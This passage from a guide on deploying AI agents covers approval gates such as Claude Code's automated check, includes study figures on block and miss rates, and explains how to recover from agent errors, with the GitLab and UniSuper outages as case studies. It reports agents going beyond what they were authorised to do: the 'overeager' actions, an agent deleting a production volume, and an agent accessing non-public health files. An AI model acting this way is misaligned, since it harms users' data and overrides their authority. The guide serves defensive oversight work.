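Claude Code's automated check follows similar principles. Anthropic lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the user's project without review. It allows the edits because the user can inspect and reverse them with version-control software. The check reviews most other actions, such as shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and requests to websites. By default, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets the agent delete jobs it created during the session. Whether the agent created something is a useful third test, because an agent that deletes its own temporary work is unlikely to harm anyone else.

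The wording of an approval also matters. Anthropic requires a user lifting a block to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. The approval covers that action once, unless the user says it is a standing approval. A dental company could do the same by asking a receptionist to approve "cancel Dr Shah's 14 appointments on Tuesday" instead of "cancel appointments".

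### What approval costs

If a task needs 20 approvals and the user takes an average of three minutes to answer each one, the task takes an hour longer. The user also can't leave the agent to work overnight. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. She was writing for Anthropic, which wants customers to use an automated check instead, but the 20-approval example supports her argument. An automated check also adds a short delay and may cost money because it runs on a language model.

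Approving actions takes people's attention as well as their time. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) later put the figure at 97% and said users might face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

If 97% of the agent's requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may well read plans more closely because plans are easier to understand and arrive less often. They may also reject a plan merely because they prefer another way to write the program, so the gap does not measure how well they notice danger.

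Some users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Adding too many approval requirements may therefore leave a deployer with fewer checks than it started with. This is another reason to limit extra reviews to the most important systems, as Amazon reportedly did.

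### People compared with an automated check

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether users notice dangerous requests. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the approval prompt for one ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

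The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated check, which uses a second language model to review the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, but the automated check's rate did not fall.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and the testers were not working on their own code. Someone who might lose a year's work would probably read the prompts more carefully than someone paid to finish an exercise. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study measured, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason to worry about routine approval, but a deployer can't use it to estimate how often its own engineers would stop a dangerous command on a system they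 know.

The results also show that a second gate may add little. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. At their usual rate, they would have blocked about 16. Together, the two would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

Anthropic had earlier tested the automated check on real actions. Staff collected 52 cases in which Claude had been "overeager", meaning that it was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The later study found a lower miss rate of 11%, but the two tests used different actions, so they do not show that the check improved. In the earlier test, the check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees'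 agents.

The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks depends on using two stages. The first is fast, makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first has blocked, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For an agent that takes 200 ordinary actions a day, adding the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 17 a day to fewer than one. A deployer whose agent could do serious harm might still prefer the first stage alone, despite the interruptions.

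Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% in sessions with the automated check. This comparison is closer to real work than the study with paid testers, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different tasks, and a language model graded the severity. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so a deployer can't use them as error rates for ordinary work.

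### Who gets the automated check by default

Anthropic introduced the automated check, which it calls auto mode, as a preview on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Large organisations and companies that used Claude through cloud providers could opt in first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

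That distinction no longer exists. Anthropic (2026) records in its list of changes to Claude Code that sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, a widely used code editor, have started in auto mode since 28 September on every plan and provider, unless a user or administrator has chosen another mode. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, still start with manual approval. Unattended runs in recent versions also start with manual approval. In these runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again starting with individuals and small teams.

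A supplier's default is a poor reason to choose a gate for a particular setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That is hard to reconcile with its own study if reviewers merely click through prompts, because the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Human review is more likely to help if the reviewer knows the system, sees few requests and has time to check what each would change. A deployer can test whether its own staff catch dangerous requests by showing them harmless imitations, just as it can test the reviewers in a READY policy with known cases.

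### How much a gate lowers the error rate

The rate of wrongful actions that get past a gate is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share the gate misses. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in every 10,000 runs. The table applies the rates from the study with paid testers to this example.

| Gate | Share blocked | Dangerous actions left per 10,000 runs | At 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
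| None | 0% | 10 | One a day |
| A person who reviews like the paid testers | 13.6% | 8.6 | Six a week |
| The automated check | 89% | 1.1 | One every nine days |

This assumes that the gate works as well in the deployer's setting as it did in the study, and that the agent does not try again after a block. But Claude Code gives the agent the reason for a block and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

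A rate of 1.1 in 10,000 is about one in 9,000 runs. That is well within the earlier severity table's limit of one in 500 for moderate errors, but more than five times its limit of one in 50,000 for serious ones. To meet the stricter limit, the gate would have to block 98% of attempts.

Removing access can achieve the same reduction without a better gate. Suppose only one run in 50 needs permission to delete anything, and the deployer withholds it from the rest. If the dangerous attempts are spread evenly across runs, only one attempt per 50,000 runs can take effect, which meets the limit even without the automated check. With the check as well, about one in 450,000 runs ends in a dangerous action. The benefit is smaller if most attempts occur in the runs that need the permission, so the deployer should count attempts in those runs separately.

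Wrongful blocks add to the cost of a gate. In 10,000 runs of 50 actions each, an automated check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would block about 2,000 by mistake while stopping about nine dangerous ones. The wrongful blocks cost little if the agent finds another way. If a person spends two minutes on each, they take 67 hours in total, or £1,200 at £18 an hour. The company then pays about £135 for each dangerous action the check stops, which is reasonable if the action would have cost £500 but wasteful if it would only have misfiled a draft.

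## How to make an agent's errors recoverable

Access limits and approval gates let some wrong actions through, and the resulting loss depends on how well the deployer can repair the damage. Two measures of this are the recovery point, which is how much recent data a restoration loses, and the recovery time, which is how long the restoration takes.

Suppose the company that sells appointment software to dentists backs up its database at 2 a.m. every day. An agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., and staff have the backup running by 7 p.m. The recovery time is four hours, and the recovery point is 13 hours because every appointment booked since 2 a.m. is gone.

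Hourly backups would have limited the data loss to an hour at most, but staff would still have needed four hours to restore the data. Practising the procedure might shorten the restoration, but would not reduce the number of bookings lost. The company should therefore decide in advance how much downtime and how much data loss it could tolerate. Four hours without a calendar would disrupt a practice's afternoon, but losing 13 hours of bookings may be worse, because the practice won't know which patients are missing from the calendar until they arrive.

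Discovering an error late makes both worse, because the newest backups may already contain the error and staff then need an older one. Railway's *Backups* describes a typical schedule, in which the hosting company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If somebody discovers an error after ten days, the daily backups from before the error are gone, and staff have to use a weekly or monthly one. After 90 days, no backup from before the error remains.

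### Five methods and the errors they repair

The table starts with the method that restores data most completely and ends with one for effects that nobody can undo.

| Method | What it repairs | What it does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Deletions that somebody notices before the delay ends | Records that the agent overwrote or edited |
| Snapshots | Deleted, overwritten or corrupted data | Loss of the storage that also holds the snapshots |
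| Backups under separate credentials | Loss of a whole system, including its snapshots | Work done since the last backup |
| Compensating actions | Wrong charges, orders and bookings | Harm that no further action can offset |
| Holding outgoing effects | Wrong emails and payments that somebody catches before release | Anything already released |

**Delayed deletion** hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, so a user can recover exactly what was there. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through the API, according to its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also planned to reconsider how narrowly customers can restrict a token, and to stop its dashboard from making backups look unavailable.

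If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday, a 48-hour delay before the deletion becomes permanent would not help. Railway emails the customer a restoration link when a deletion begins, which helps if somebody reads it by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

The delay can also confuse whoever ordered the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw that some volumes were still listed, assumed the deletion commands had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command. The service should therefore reply that it has scheduled the deletion, and the agent's credential should not allow it to shorten the delay.

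**Snapshots** are copies of a disk or database at one moment. Unlike delayed deletion, they can also restore overwritten records, but restoring one discards the good work done since. Point-in-time recovery also saves a log of every change, so staff can return the database to its state just before the agent's command.

According to Railway's *Postgres backups restores*, restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so staff who start with Monday's backup cannot then try Tuesday's. They should start with the newest backup that might be sound and work backwards. An agent should not have permission to restore backups, because it could delete all the newer ones by restoring an old one.

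**Backups under separate credentials** survive even if the agent deletes everything its own credential can reach. The live system can have a credential that adds new backups but cannot change or delete old ones. A separate account with the same provider is enough to protect against the agent, but using a separate provider also protects against the provider's own mistakes. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to a new introduction to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). A Railway customer with a recent copy elsewhere could at least have started moving to another host.

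**Compensating actions**, such as refunds, work best if the developers have prepared one for each step. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a hire car, and the flight turns out to be on the wrong day. The harness can cancel the car, the hotel and the flight in that order, a pattern that database researchers call a saga. The harness needs each booking's confirmation number to do this, so it has to record the number as soon as the booking succeeds. Each cancellation may cost a fee and can itself fail, so somebody has to check that all three went through.

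**Holding outgoing effects** means keeping an email, payment or order in a queue before sending it. The dental company could hold its agent's messages for 15 minutes while a program compares the number of messages with the number of appointments the agent moved. If the agent has moved 14 appointments and written 900 messages, the program stops the queue before any patient receives one. Unlike an approval gate, a queue releases each action automatically unless a person or program stops it, so it delays work less. But it gives no protection if no person or program checks the queue during those 15 minutes.

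### GitLab in 2017

A company can set up several of these methods and find that none works as planned. In an incident that didn't involve AI, GitLab, which hosts code and project records for software developers, deleted its live database on 31 January 2017. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why most of the company's backups were useless.

GitLab.com kept its database on a primary server, and a second server copied every change. That evening the copying failed under heavy load. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the second server's data directory, but at about 23:30 ran the deletion on the primary server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

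The staff then went through their options:

- **The second server** was empty, because engineers had wiped it earlier that evening while trying to restart the copying.
- **The daily database backups** did not exist. The backup program was made for an older version of the database and stopped with an error every time. It reported the errors by email, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they failed a check on the sender.
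- **Disk snapshots from the cloud provider** did not cover the database servers. GitLab had assumed that its other backups were sufficient.
- **Snapshots made for the staging system** worked. GitLab took one every day to copy live data into staging, and the latest was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had taken another at 17:20 for a load test.

GitLab restored the 17:20 snapshot. The recovery point was therefore a little over six hours, though the company gives the end of the lost period as 23:30 in one place and midnight in another. Without the load test, users would have lost almost four times as many hours of work. GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. Staff finished the restoration at around 18:00 the next day, so the recovery time was about 18 and a half hours. Nearly all of that time went into copying data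 from the slow disks that GitLab used for staging to save money.

The copy also lacked the live system's webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services. GitLab removed them from staging data so that a test could not send them by accident, and staff had to recover them from a second copy. Staff also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that no new record could reuse a lost record's number. This is worth considering when restoring an agent's database too. If a customer has an email about booking 5012 and the restored system gives that number to somebody else, the customer might later cancel a stranger's booking.

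Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, and because the error messages never arrived, a failed backup looked like a successful one. A daily check for a new backup of the expected size would have revealed that the store was empty. GitLab afterwards began taking hourly snapshots and planned to automate test restorations and make one person responsible for the durability of its data.

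The company put recovery ahead of blocking dangerous commands, because blocking one command leaves many other ways to lose data. This makes sense for engineers who need hundreds of commands. An agent that does one narrow job needs only a few, so its deployer can block dangerous commands and provide recovery too.

### UniSuper in 2024

In May 2024, the Australian retirement fund UniSuper lost a large part of its computer systems, again without any AI involved. It had more than 647,000 members and over A$135 billion in investments at the time. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to a field that Google staff left blank in an internal tool. They were using the tool in early 2023 to set up a private cloud (a group of virtual machines and networks reserved for one customer) for UniSuper. Because the field was blank, the tool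 gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year, and Google's system deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested the deletion, and Google sends warnings before deletions that customers request.

Google says the deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds and left its account and the other private clouds intact, though news reports often describe the loss of the whole account. According to UniSuper's joint statement with Google Cloud (2024), UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations to protect against outages, but the deletion removed both copies. Atlassian's synchronised copies had the same weakness.

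UniSuper said that copies held with another service provider reduced the data loss and greatly helped the restoration. Google later credited backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, together with another company's backup software. Both kinds probably helped. But if Google's account is right, The Pragmatic Engineer goes too far in claiming that UniSuper would have lost all the data it kept with Google without a third-party backup. Google has an obvious interest in saying that its storage survived, and UniSuper confirmed only in general terms which copies it used.

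The copies prevented any loss of member data, according to UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025). Full restoration still took up to 14 days because staff from both organisations had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, along with the network and security settings that let them work together. A deployer whose backups contain only the database should therefore also keep a copy of those settings, and estimate the recovery time by rebuilding a system from nothing at least once.

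### Returning an agent to an earlier state

Researchers have begun to build recovery into the agent itself, so that it can go back a few steps and try again. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, published in August, describe a system that works as follows:

1. Each time the model is about to decide on an action, the system saves a checkpoint. It contains the agent's context, which is the text the model works from, and the state of the files in its working folder.
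2. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list of short descriptions.
3. The agent writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The system restores both the files and the context from the checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet together. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the share of tasks completed rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. With two other harnesses, it rose by 23 and 16 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks by other researchers, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When the agent instead restarted from the beginning with notes on earlier attempts, it completed only 70.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

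Taking an agent back partway through a task can work better than letting it carry on or making it start over. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing any. It ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and chose the right mode.

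Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Success fell to 43.9% when the system didn't restore the files and to 51.2% when it didn't include the note, both below the 62.2% of an agent that never goes back. An incomplete rollback can evidently be worse than none, perhaps because the agent's beliefs no longer match its files.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary work. After each failed attempt in the test, the agent received feedback on which requirement it had not met, which a company's live system seldom provides. Zhuang and colleagues also built the set of tasks on which AgentRewind produced its largest gains, and they measured completed tasks rather than damage prevented. AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It cannot undo a network request or a change in another company's service, so it would not have brought back PocketOS's volume.

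*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Most of the attention went to storing and retrieving that information, and less to correcting or removing it. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability". It maps a chosen field and is not a complete count, but the gap matters in practice. If an agent deletes a customer's data because it has stored the false belief that the account is a test account, restoring the data leaves that belief in place, and the agent may delete the data again.

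### Why a restored agent may repeat its mistake

An agent without long-term memory can also repeat an error after being restored. The model receives the same text, has the same tools and meets the same obstacle, so it may well choose the same command. If PocketOS had restored its database and restarted the agent with the same credential mismatch and the same token in the file, nothing would have prevented a second deletion.

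In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They estimated that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information that a local restoration does not reach.

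Anthropic's AI model Claude read and classified all the runs, and no human checked a sample of its classifications. The figure of 35 is also a judgment about what would have happened, because Wang and colleagues did not restore the agents and rerun them. The runs came from question-answering and programming tasks, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. The study is therefore better evidence of why agents fail at tasks than of how to repair damage to a business.

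Its findings on timing can still help a deployer choose a restoration point. The error typically entered after 18% of the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. A deployer who goes back only a few steps from the visible failure will often restore a state that already contains the error. Checkpoints are also of little use if nothing detects that the agent needs to return to one. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

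Someone therefore has to change something before restarting the agent. In a programming task, it may be enough to give the agent a note on the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the note has to separate lessons from facts that the rollback has made false. "The export program overwrites its source files" is still true after a restoration, but "I have already backed up the source files" may not be. In the paper's method, a second model also reviews the agent's progress at intervals, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. The paper reports that the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. After an error that damaged a live system, a note is too weak, like any other instruction, and the deployer should remove the permission that made the error possible.

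### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays a supplier's £900 invoice and then corrupts a spreadsheet. The harness returns the agent to the checkpoint, which restores the spreadsheet but also removes any record of the payment from the agent's context. The invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The bank has no reason to object, because two £900 payments to one supplier are ordinary.

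A lost reply can cause the same error without any rollback. If the bank makes the payment but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and try again.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If the bank receives a second request with the same label, it does not pay again. Wang and colleagues point out that this is harder with an agent, because the model rewrites the request each time. If the harness calculates the label from the wording, "Invoice 881, March" and "March invoice no. 881" produce different labels and the bank pays both.

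Two tests that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that agents often duplicate changes when researchers create the conditions for it. In one, leading models did so in 56% to 74% of trials where a change was still in progress or the request for it arrived twice. Adding a key to every change reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the other, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

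Developers can avoid most duplicates by taking the label from something that does not change, such as the supplier's invoice number. The harness should also record every payment, email and order in a log that rollbacks do not alter, and check that log before sending another. If the log contains a payment without a confirmation, the harness should check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again. AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by restoring the steps before the checkpoint from its records instead of running them again, but a payment made after the checkpoint could still happen twice.

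### How recovery changes the acceptable error rate

A deployer that can repair an error can accept it more often. For the agent that deletes expired records and saves $5 per run, the limit for a $50,000 error was 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 error-free runs to confirm. Now suppose that staff can restore the records 95% of the time, and that a successful restoration reduces the loss to $2,000. The expected loss from one wrongful deletion is

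0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $4,400

The limit becomes $5/$4,400, or about 1 in 880, so the test needs about 2,640 error-free runs. At 1,000 runs a day, that many runs take less than three days instead of a month.

| Share of restorations that work | Expected loss | Highest error rate | Error-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | $26,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 15,600 |
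| 80% | $11,600 | 1 in 2,320 | 6,960 |
| 95% | $4,400 | 1 in 880 | 2,640 |
| 99% | $2,480 | 1 in 496 | 1,488 |

At a 95% success rate, more than half of the expected loss comes from the one restoration in 20 that fails, so making restoration more reliable helps more than making it cheaper. Raising the success rate to 99% lowers the expected loss to $2,480, while halving the cost of each successful restoration lowers it only to $3,450.

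All of this depends on the company having tested its restorations. Suppose it assumes that 95% of restorations will succeed, but its backups are as empty as GitLab's were. If the agent errs once in 880 runs, its errors then cost an average of $57 per run, while each run saves $5. At 1,000 runs a day, the company loses about $52,000 a day until it discovers the problem. That should happen soon, since the agent errs about once a day.

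The rule of three also applies to restorations, so about 60 test restorations without a failure rule out a success rate below 95%, with 95% confidence. A company that tests once a week would need more than a year to run that many, but one that runs an automatic test every night would need two months. The tests should use the real backups at their full size, and the company should repeat them after any change to the database software, since a version mismatch disabled GitLab's daily backups. It should count a test as successful only if the restored system works and staff finished within the planned time.

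Recovery lowers the average loss but not the worst one. Restoration will still sometimes fail and leave staff facing the full $50,000, so a cap on the worst loss has to assume that it fails. The looser limit of 1 error in 880 may also be impractical, because at 1,000 runs a day staff would have to restore records more than once a day on average.

### What recovery cannot reach

Backups can restore lost data, but they don't help once someone has seen data they shouldn't have. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Such access can't be undone, so the organisation responsible can only limit the consequences, and to do that the people concerned need to know quickly.

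How much the people affected can still do depends on when the access happened, when somebody discovered it and when the organisation told them. Suppose the dental company's agent sends a list of patients' names and phone numbers to the wrong practice on 1 March. The company discovers this on 4 March and tells the patients on 20 March. For 19 days, a patient who receives a call from someone claiming to be her dentist has no reason to be suspicious. Better monitoring might have prevented the first three days of this delay. The company could have prevented most of the other 16 by writing to her as soon as it knew, even if it did not yet know why the agent had chosen that address.

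The company should also find out where else the data went. The agent's harness may have saved the file in a log, and the agent may have put part of it into its long-term memory. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary. Deleting every copy immediately would destroy the evidence of what the agent disclosed and to whom, so it is better to lock the logs first and erase the personal data when the investigation no longer needs it.

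### What to do after an error

Before an agent starts work, the deployer should write down the following steps, the name of the person who will carry out each one, and a phone number for the hosting company.

1. **Stop the agent.** Revoke its credential, because telling it to stop only adds another instruction to the conversation. Stop any other copies and scheduled runs, and freeze the queue of outgoing messages and payments.
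2. **Preserve the logs.** Save the conversation, the tool calls and the hosting company's own records somewhere the agent cannot reach. Do this before restoring anything, because a rollback may erase the evidence. If there is time, copy the damaged data too, since it may contain good work that the backup lacks.
3. **Restore the data.** Ask the hosting company which copies exist, then restore the best one to a separate system and check it there. Keep automatic messages switched off until the check is complete, so that the restored system doesn't send old reminders again. Then compare it with the bank's records and the sent emails, because payments and messages made after the recovery point really happened even though the restored database has no record of them.
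4. **Tell those affected.** Say what has gone wrong, what they should do in the meantime and when they will hear more. After a disclosure, this step comes before restoration. GitLab published its working notes and showed the recovery live on YouTube, where about 5,000 people watched at the peak, but its public monitoring site could not cope with the number of visitors. The company should therefore keep its list of contacts and its status page on a system that the agent cannot damage.
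5. **Lower the agent's permissions until the cause is known.** The agent can usually go on reading data and preparing changes for a person to make. To look for the cause, start at the beginning of the log and not at the harmful command, since the error may have entered much earlier. Then recreate the situation on a test copy, make the correction and check that the agent no longer repeats the action. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should not get the permission back.
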